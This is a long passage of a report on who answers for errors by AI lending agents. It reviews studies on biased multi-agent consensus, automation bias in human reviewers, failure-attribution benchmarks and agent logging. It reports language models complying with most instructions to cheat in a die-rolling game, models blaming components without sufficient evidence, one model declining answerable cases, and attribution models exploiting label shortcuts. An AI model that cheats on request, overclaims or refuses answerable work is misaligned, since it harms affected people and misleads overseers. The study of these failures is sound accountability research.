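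Discussion can make matters worse, because the models influence each other. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows an equation from the physics of magnets to describe this:

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh[\beta(J m_t + h)]$$

The average opinion *m* runs from −1, if everyone chooses one option, to +1, if everyone chooses the other. The initial bias is *h*, the pressure to conform is *J*, and *β* is larger when the models' answers are less random. With *β* = 1 and a slight bias of *h* = 0.05, opinion settles near 0.10 when *J* = 0.5, a split of 55% to 45%. When *J* = 1.5, it settles near 0.88, and 94% choose the favoured option. The equation is exact only for very large groups, and in small ones the change is more gradual.

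Okawa found the predicted pattern in experiments where agents chose investments or judged AI answers. When sampling was nearly deterministic, small initial biases became a consensus within a round or two. Adding randomness and mixing different kinds of agents each weakened the effect. Neither task involved race or gender, so the size of the effect in lending is still unknown.

Discussion can appear to reduce or increase gender bias in predictions of income and credit risk, depending on the measure. Madigan and colleagues found that it reduced the gap between men and women in recall (the share of actual positives that the system finds) by a median of 80% on both datasets. But it increased the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) by a median of 6% for income and 10% for credit.

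*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another design, in which several models assess the same case without seeing each other's answers, and one more model compares the answers and writes the decision. This prevents the first models from persuading one another to agree. But the last model's own bias can settle any disagreement, as the judge's could in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Bandara and colleagues argue that the design reduces bias, though their evaluation concentrates on making disagreements visible and decisions traceable. A bank that adopted the design would still need to run a paired audit on the final decisions.

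## Experiments with people who review an agent's decisions

Companies usually rely on a human reviewer to catch any remaining bias or error in an agent's recommendations. Under EU law, these reviewers are expected to guard against discrimination as well as inaccuracy, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. The main worry is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people working with automated systems also overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The officer who confirmed Ms Marsh's refusal made that kind of mistake.

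### Shortlisting with a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants in the United States shortlist candidates for 16 jobs. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people. Two of the candidates were White men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any round in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining shortlist included one or two White men.

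Participants first chose without AI. In three further rounds they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations, setting the moderate bias to match the racial preferences of three real language models that rank résumés. Some participants saw the same bias in reverse. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White men | Share of shortlists favouring White men |
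|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% |

For badly paid jobs, people followed the severe bias about 85% of the time.

The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment therefore shows that a reviewer can make a series of defensible choices and still pass on a bias, but it doesn't show people accepting a worse candidate. Moderate bias is also nearly impossible to notice in a single shortlist, since it only appears in the totals. Distrust gave little protection. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against White men still cut the probability of favouring them for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage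 points.

Participants seemed to show less bias when they first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports a 13% drop in bias, although the paper's evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. People who took the test first chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs, but they also chose Asian candidates less often for low-paid ones, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

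### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Recruiters and bankers might be harder to sway than online volunteers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

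Some professionals worked without AI, and others saw grades from a conventional statistical model, not a language model. The "generic" version of the model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which version they had.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. But they seemed to follow the advice very little. They chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair version no more than the discriminatory one.

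A weak influence can still produce discrimination if it always favours the same group. Suppose reviewers would otherwise split evenly, and a recommendation raises the favoured applicant's chance to 55%. In 1,000 pairs where the AI recommends the man, they would choose about 550 men and 450 women. Overriding the AI for unrelated reasons doesn't remove this gap, so a high override rate doesn't prove that review is working.

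### When the advice is wrong

Benefits caseworkers faced questions that had a correct answer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Most saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on 35 comparable questions:

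| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 38% | 73% | 19% |

These figures show how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. If it is right with probability *q*, caseworkers do better with it on easy questions when

$$0.85q + 0.30(1-q) > 0.75,$$

which requires *q* to be above about 0.82. On hard questions, the same calculation gives only about 0.17. An adviser can therefore be valuable for unusual cases and harmful for routine ones. (Only four of the questions were easy, so 0.82 is a rough figure.) The calculation assumes that people trust good and bad chatbots equally, which is close to what happened. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of just 0.04 with its real accuracy.

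Training in AI doesn't remove the problem for doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

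Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

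Pathologists resisted bad advice better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, of which 12 (0.2%) met its strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The rate is low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times, and the 12 cases are 10% of those errors. The other 108 probably include some errors that the pathologists caught and some cases that they would have misread anyway.

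### What helps a reviewer catch errors

A reviewer can form an independent view by judging the case before seeing the recommendation. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this when estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. After seeing the AI's estimate, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. They also corrected 29 of their own mistakes, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure. It isn't clear that judging first makes people more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. But a bank that records its officers' initial judgements can still learn how often they disagree with the agent.

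Reviewers also need information they can check. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An explanation doesn't necessarily make checking easier. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to undo the harm from a biased AI. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists relied on a model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. A memo listing each of Ms Marsh's debts and its source would have shown the officer a car loan to check against the bank statements.

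More time helps only if people use it to check the advice they are given. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without one, so they apparently didn't verify the suggestion as a separate step. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the errors from following bad advice larger but no more frequent. An officer who has 20 minutes but only a one-page memo has nothing to check the memo against.

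None of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority to overrule the machine, so the evidence on that comes from interviews. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank that makes officers justify every override, but not their agreement with the agent, gives them a reason to agree.

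### Fifty errors in a thousand cases

Suppose a loan agent handles 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. An officer who reads the agent's memo first catches 30% of the errors, while one who assesses the documents before opening the memo catches 70%. These percentages are invented, but they are close to the caseworkers' results on easy questions when they saw a wrong suggestion and when they saw none, respectively. Officers who assess the documents first will also overturn some of the 950 correct decisions, assumed here to be 2%.

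| | Memo first | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors caught | 15 | 35 |
| Agent's errors missed | 35 | 15 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 19 |
| Errors that remain | 35 | 34 |

The stricter review catches 20 more errors but barely improves the total, because when an agent is right 95% of the time, even a small rate of mistaken overrides matters. The caseworkers got 15% of easy questions wrong despite a correct suggestion. At that rate, an officer would wrongly override about 140 good decisions, and the bank would do better with no review. Sending disagreements to a second officer would help and takes little extra work. When officers read the documents first, there are only 54 disagreements, made up of the 35 errors caught and the 19 mistaken overrides.

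The officer signs all of these decisions, but the blame should depend on what the officer could see. If the memo gave some sign of trouble in 20 of the 50 faulty cases, an officer who read only the memo and caught 15 errors can be at fault for at most five of the remaining 35. The memo gave no sign of the other 30, so responsibility for those lies with the application developer that designed the memo and the managers who told officers to rely on it. Blaming the officer for all 35 would create a moral crumple zone.

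When the officer saw the documents first, they had the evidence in every case, so they are partly responsible for the 15 missed errors and 19 mistaken overrides. But even a competent person makes some mistakes, and the bank accepted that when it chose the procedure. Under either procedure, the application developer is still accountable for an agent that got 50 cases wrong.

### From the experiment to the office

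Researchers plant many errors because they need enough to measure. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their last 40 suggestions wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan faced errors in half their cases. A loan officer may see one bad memo in 20, or one in 500, and could easily stop looking for errors. Experiments that last half an hour can't measure this loss of attention over months, or show whether people learn an agent's weaknesses.

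The consequences also differ from those in real hiring. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment earned $8.65, no applicant lost a job, and nobody risked a lawsuit or a reprimand. Real recruiters might take more care, but they also have to meet targets and please their managers. Testing professionals solves only part of this problem, because the bankers in Italy and Germany were still judging strangers in an online game.

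Studies in real workplaces are rarer and measure different things. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the assessment, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in it. The Los Angeles caseworkers' chatbot also had a 14-week trial in real use, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that usage tended to decline. An experiment that puts a suggestion on every screen can't measure whether people would stop asking for one.

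### Whom people blame

When an error gets through, the public may assign blame less carefully than in the loan example. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American online participants read stories in which a person and an AI contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each one's blame from 0 to 100, and the two ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

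| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks AI to make money; AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks person to make money; person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed whoever chose the crime, but they blamed an AI less than a person for following the same order, with ratings of 47 and 87. A loan officer who carries out an agent's recommendation is in a similar position to the person who followed the order, except that the officer doesn't know anything is wrong. None of the stories included a reviewer who approves an AI's mistake in good faith, so the experiment doesn't directly test the moral crumple zone.

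Adding another party reduced blame for the human user but not for the AI. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer and the AI as causing the harm about equally, and they rated the user lower than in the original story, even though leaving the AI unsupervised was an extra reason to criticise the user. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model plus a tool that carries out its instructions, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Different people rated the two versions, and the later group was about eight years older on average, which might account for some of the drop. Still, a bank could reduce its blame by describing its agent as a long chain of components, even if its own conduct were no better.

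These ratings concern a deliberate crime, and people may assign blame differently for an honest mistake. Carro and Lagnado cite mixed results from other settings, including a healthcare study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally.

### Cheating through a machine

Handing a task to a machine can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people roll a die in private and earn one cent for each point they report. Reporting ten rolls honestly pays 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes pays 60.

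In a game with 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Participants in other groups had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Honesty fell to about 75% when they had to write a rule for each roll, and to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same.

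Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. A bank manager who tells an agent to minimise defaults might similarly get discrimination without asking for it, though an experiment with 25 cents at stake can't show how often managers would accept that outcome. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they didn't request significantly more cheating from a language model than from a human assistant. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they asked humans to declare (85.0%).

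Across the two games, human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Newer models may refuse more often, but a company that replaces staff with an agent may lose people who would have refused to cheat.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting the die rolls. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. To protect loan applicants with such a specific warning, a bank would have to know in advance which kind of misconduct to forbid.

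## Tests of tracing a failure to the component that caused it

When a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, someone may later need to identify the agent and the step in the execution trace that caused the failure. Engineers call this failure attribution. A company that repairs the wrong component will see the same failure again, and in a dispute between a bank and its suppliers, the finding may determine which of them must account for the failure. Reading traces by hand is slow, so most of the research tests whether language models can do it.

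### What counts as the decisive error

The usual definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. A run *τ* is a sequence of steps, each taken by one agent. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace step *t* with a correct one, let the agents carry on from there, and call the new run *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾. Step *t* is a decisive error if the original run fails and the new one succeeds. A run can have several decisive errors, and the benchmark holds the earliest responsible:

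$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\}.$$

Suppose the software company rebuilt its loan agent as a team of five agents, dropped the instruction to prefer the credit file, and ran Ms Marsh's application again:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it lead to approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document reader | Lists the payments in the bank statements, with none for the car loan after March | Nothing to correct |
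| 2 | Credit searcher | Reports the car loan as current, leaving out that the entry dates from February | Yes |
| 3 | Calculator | Divides $1,750 by $4,000 and gets 43.75% | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Checker | Has the job of comparing debts with statements; reports no conflict | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | Recommends refusal because the figure is over 40% | Nothing to correct |

If the credit searcher had given the date of the entry, the calculator would have looked at the statements and left that loan out of the debts. If the checker had noticed that the payments stopped, it would have sent the figure back. Either correction brings the debts down to 35% of income and gets Ms Marsh the loan she applied for. Steps 2 and 4 are therefore both decisive errors, and under the "earliest" rule the credit searcher is responsible.

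Both steps pass the test equally well, so the rule that selects step 2 is a convention for breaking the tie, and other researchers break it differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistake as recoverable for as long as some later component has the explicit job of catching it. It would assign this failure to step 4, where the checker missed the mistake. Two careful annotators could therefore agree on every fact about the run and still attribute the failure to different steps.

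The definition also depends on what counts as a correct step. If the writer had recommended approval, the run would have succeeded, and by that reasoning the last step of almost any failed run is a decisive error. Avoiding this requires defining a correct step as one in which the agent does its own job properly with the information it has, so somebody must first decide what each agent's job was.

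### The first benchmark and the newest scores

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step, though they were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. The best method in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

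Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on part of the benchmark, separating its short runs (9 steps on average) from its long ones (29 steps):

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
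| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single run. An investigator who relied on the best model in each column would still start from the wrong step in nearly half of the short runs and about six in ten of the long ones.

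Zheng and colleagues think that models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to identify that step. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, the best prompt found the step in 14% of short runs and the probe found it in 48%. But the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was given none, so the probe may partly have learned patterns in this benchmark's labels. The probe reached 37% even on a model with half a billion parameters, which is a reason to suspect this.

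### What the trace has to contain

Who&When's traces record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of its failures, developers can't reliably trace the cause from these records. They therefore built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures from three agent systems with complete inputs, settings and tool results. Their best method for reading a finished trace found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they withheld the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

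In all these tests, the method was also given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the same trace-reading method found the responsible agent 59.1% of the time and the responsible step 26.1% of the time. A bank that has just received a complaint is closer to having no answer, because it doesn't yet know whether the applicant should have got the loan. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for this job and adapted its software too. It beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at naming the responsible agent on these traces.

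Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, examined which parts of a trace matter for locating a fault. In each of 216 faulty runs, a team of components had to update one record, such as a customer's order. Early in the run, the researchers made one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. No error was visible until several steps later, when other components looked up the reference and updated the wrong record, and a final check failed. With the full trace, five models found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of runs.

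Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to fields that fit OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, two widely known standards for logging software. The models still recognised nearly every failure, but they found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always pointed to the update of the wrong record, where the damage first showed. The most important missing information was what each component had decided. Deleting only that reduced accuracy to zero for every model. Zhu and Pu had partly built this result into the test by making the runs in pairs that differed only in which component made the wrong decision. The result is still a useful warning for a bank, because a log can record a successful call to the credit database without recording which debts the agent took from it.

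Some records don't contain enough information to identify the component that caused a failure. Zhu and Pu prepared pairs of runs with identical visible records, although the fault had begun in different components. The correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, which the instructions explicitly allowed. With detailed records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max blamed a specific component every time, GPT-5.5 in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. With sparse records, none of the models did. A detailed record that lacks the crucial evidence may therefore be more dangerous than a sparse one, because it gives a model enough material to blame a component with confidence.

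Instructing the models to first rule out other origins reduced these unsupported answers to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5. It made no difference to the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol also became too cautious, declining to answer in 34% of cases where the evidence was sufficient, up from 24%.

### When experts disagree

People don't agree on which steps caused a failure either, as In, Kim and colleagues found in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts read 289 failed runs and marked every step that they thought had led to the failure. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one. Much depended on how each expert thought the agents should have approached the task. For example, someone who expects a web search first will call it a mistake to start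 by writing code, while someone who considers both approaches reasonable will look for the mistake in a later step.

The researchers conclude that a failure often has no single correct attribution, and that models appear bad at attributing failures largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The researchers scored models on how highly they ranked the steps that most experts had marked. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

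The models clearly weren't guessing, but the rest of the conclusion is too strong. The 0.44 is a ranking score that gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the 14.2% step accuracy on Who&When. A step that only one expert marked might reflect a legitimate view or a slip. The three experts worked independently, and nobody reran the systems to see whose correction would have helped. On TraceElephant, where the annotators had complete traces and a rule for recoverable mistakes, agreement on the step was 0.64 before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better records and a stated rule probably remove some but not all of the disagreement.

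### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by planting the mistake themselves. *Who&When Pro*, released in 2026, contains 12,326 failures made this way. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the inserted error made it fail. Each planted step therefore fits the definition of a decisive error, and it is a natural choice for the earliest one because everything before it came from a successful run.

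Planted errors can be easy to find without following the agents' discussion, however. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to compare the words and letter combinations in each step, without a language model. It found 90.86% of the planted errors in the benchmark's text runs but only 27.06% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. With the content words hidden, it still found 86.75% of the planted errors, so it could hardly have been following what the agents were discussing. On agent frameworks kept out of its training, its overall accuracy fell to 49.03%, slightly below the 49.38% achieved by always naming the last step.

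Language models learn such shortcuts too. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models trained on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on runs from the ALFAgent system. They had learned to look for the place where the agent's written reasoning stops. Adding task-related reasoning after that place lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, found a similar flaw in their own data, which listed the permissions given to software agents. In one part, the permission that a task needed always came first, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a score until the labelling process is public and someone has checked it for shortcuts. That seems right, and it also applies to a supplier's claim of 90% accuracy at finding the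 fault.

### Always blaming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a method that always blames the last step of a run without reading any of it. They used simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A run failed if the final state of the database was wrong, for example if it held an incorrect booking. In three sets of failures by agents built on Llama models, the last step matched the labelled cause 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the whole run, did worse on all three sets.

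To label the decisive step in a failure, Naagarajan and Streif worked out what the database should have looked like at the end. They then checked after each of the agent's changes whether the correct actions could still produce that result. They labeled the first change that made it impossible as the decisive step. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had such a step.

In the other 530, the agent had left something undone. One airline agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred them to a human without making the reservation change the task required. The agent could still have made the change at that point, so no earlier step had ruled it out. For omissions like this, the researchers labelled the step where the agent gave up, so the label always fell at or near the end of the run. When they scored only the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the advantage of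 naming the last step almost disappeared.

They propose that benchmarks report the lift, which is a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that ignores content:

$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\mathrm{pos}}.$$

Here *f* is the method, and *A*_pos is the accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever does best. In one airline set, a method based on the model's activations found 53% of the labelled steps and the last-step rule found 88%, a lift of −35 points. On the short runs of Who&When, GPT-4o found 30% and the first-step rule found 16%, a lift of +14 points, though this set was too small to rule out luck. Only six of 30 comparisons showed a clear gain, all on a benchmark of mathematical solutions. Some published systems do better than the methods Naagarajan and Streif ran. The best reported accuracy on the short Who&When runs is 51.6%, more than three times the first-step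 rule's.

The labelling convention also affected the judges' scores. In one airline set, Mistral-Small-24B matched the labels in 41% of failures. It matched 85% once the researchers explained that the decisive step in an omission is the point where the agent gives up, so most of its earlier mismatches came from using a different definition of the decisive step rather than from misreading the runs.

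Naagarajan and Streif found no point of no return in nine failures out of ten, but those failures may still have causes, because a point of no return is a more demanding criterion than the decisive error defined in Who&When. If the airline agent had changed the reservation instead of transferring the customer, the run would have succeeded, so its last step was a decisive error under the Who&When definition. The share of failures with a point of no return also varies widely between settings. With the same Llama model, it was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop, and with GPT-4.1 on a telecommunications benchmark it was 87%. A run may also contain several errors. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated traces, 81.1% of 143 runs had more than one, with about four on average.

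People have to notice a silent failure before they can trace its cause. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares a model's activations at each step with those from runs known to have succeeded. Given one failed and one successful run, the monitor rated the failed run as more unusual 79% of the time. Using only the number of steps identified the failed run 72% of the time. A language model that judged each transcript classified 99% of the runs as failures.

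Most of the monitor's alerts would still be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the bank lets the monitor flag 10% of the successful ones. The monitor would raise about 127 alerts, 95 of them false. If only 10 runs fail, about 94% of the alerts would be false. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

### Running it again

Replaying a failed run with a correction can settle disputes about the cause that reading the run's log can't, but only if the researcher allows for chance, because a failed run may succeed on a second attempt with nothing corrected. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares every proposed correction with a placebo at the same step. If a loan run succeeds in eight of ten reruns with the correction and in three of ten with the placebo, the correction has added five successes.

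The idea of one decisive step is less natural when success is a matter of probability. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) treats human labels as judgements that need checking, and measures the value of each prefix, meaning the run up to a given step. In the five-agent example, the chance of a correct decision for Ms Marsh might be 90% after step 1, 50% after step 2 and 5% after step 4. The searcher would then have lowered that chance by 40 points and the checker by 45, but the "earliest" rule would still blame the searcher.

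A rerun also has to start from the same state as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard that includes checks on this. In a test environment, the restored copies were identical in all 144 checks, and the procedure detected all 45 deliberate changes. But it can't detect changes to anything the saved state left out, and a bank's copy wouldn't include the outside credit database. If the lender has reported the closing date since the refusal, the rerun will approve Ms Marsh, and the bank may conclude that its agent works correctly.

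### From a step to a party

Suppose that replay confirms step 2 as the earliest decisive error. The bank now knows which component failed, but a component can't apologise or pay. The same step is compatible with quite different accounts of who should answer for it:

| Why the credit searcher reported the loan as current | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|
| Its instructions told it to trust the credit file | Application developer |
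| The database doesn't show when a lender last updated an entry | Tool provider |
| The instructions were clear, but the model ignores them in rare cases | Model developer for the fault; application developer for the testing |
| The bank switched off the date check to save time | Bank |

None of these reasons is a step in the run, because people wrote the instructions months earlier and chose the database. A method that searches only the steps will identify a component as the cause even when every component worked as designed. This is a serious limitation because flawed design is a common cause of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that in MAST, a study of more than 1,600 traces, flawed system design and breakdowns in coordination did as much harm as errors by individual models.

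Some evidence suggests that people can distinguish an agent's mistake from a defect in its assignment. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of software engineering tasks, human annotators agreed almost perfectly on this distinction (0.929 out of 1). The best automated judge, which could run the code, reached 0.833 agreement. Weaker judges attributed failures to the assignment too often and produced plausible justifications for the agent's mistakes. A bank should therefore be wary if its supplier uses a weak model to investigate a failure and concludes that the bank's own data was at fault.

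Omissions are harder to assign than actions. The checker in step 4 missed the car loan, but the document reader also had the statements and didn't mention it. Only the checker's omission counts as an error, because only the checker had the job of comparing debts with statements. An omission therefore counts only if the component had a duty to act, and the trace contains duties only if somebody wrote them down. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a company could shift responsibility to a checker by giving it the job of catching everything, however little it can see. If the checker is a loan officer with four minutes per file, the officer becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

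A failure with joint causes can have no decisive error. Suppose Ms Marsh's credit file listed two car loans she had already paid off, each at $350 a month, and a different agent missed each mistake. Her monthly debt payments would come to $2,100, or 52.5% of her income. Correcting one mistake would reduce this to 43.75%, which is still too high. Each agent's maker could truthfully say that correcting its own agent's mistake wouldn't have changed the result, which makes this a clear case of the problem of many hands.

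The test from legal theory that Porter and colleagues suggest gives a better answer here. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Her genuine debts of $1,400 aren't enough for a refusal on their own, but they are when either old loan is added, so both mistakes count as causes.

A bank could also apply the counterfactual to a design choice instead of a step. It could rerun 1,000 old cases, first with the instruction to prefer the credit file and then with an instruction to flag every conflict. If wrong refusals fell from 50 to 20, the first instruction would account for roughly 30 of them, even though no trace includes the step of writing that instruction. If the bank had asked for short memos without warnings, it might share the blame for those 30 with the application developer.

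## Designs for identity, permission and records

To work out who should answer for an agent's faulty step, an investigator needs the trace and also records of whose agent acted, who authorised it, who wrote its instructions and what data it used. These records must exist before anything goes wrong. Engineers and governance researchers have proposed several ways to create them, but most exist only as written proposals or as prototypes tested by their own designers.

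### Naming the agent

When a bank's agent requests a credit file, the request may identify only the bank's account. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose attaching an agent identifier to such requests. The identifier could link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each running copy of a system, such as a single chat session. Chan thinks identifiers are most justified where systems make financial transactions or contact real people.

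An identifier would help Ms Marsh if the lender eventually reported that she had paid off her car loan. The database owner could then tell the bank which run had used the old entry, and the bank could reopen her application.

*Visibility into AI Agents* also suggests that deployers and tool providers each keep activity logs. The bank's log would show how the agent used the credit file, and the database's log would show what data the database had supplied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have developers build the logging, deployers adapt it to their own use and protect it from tampering, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keep the records consistent across organisations.

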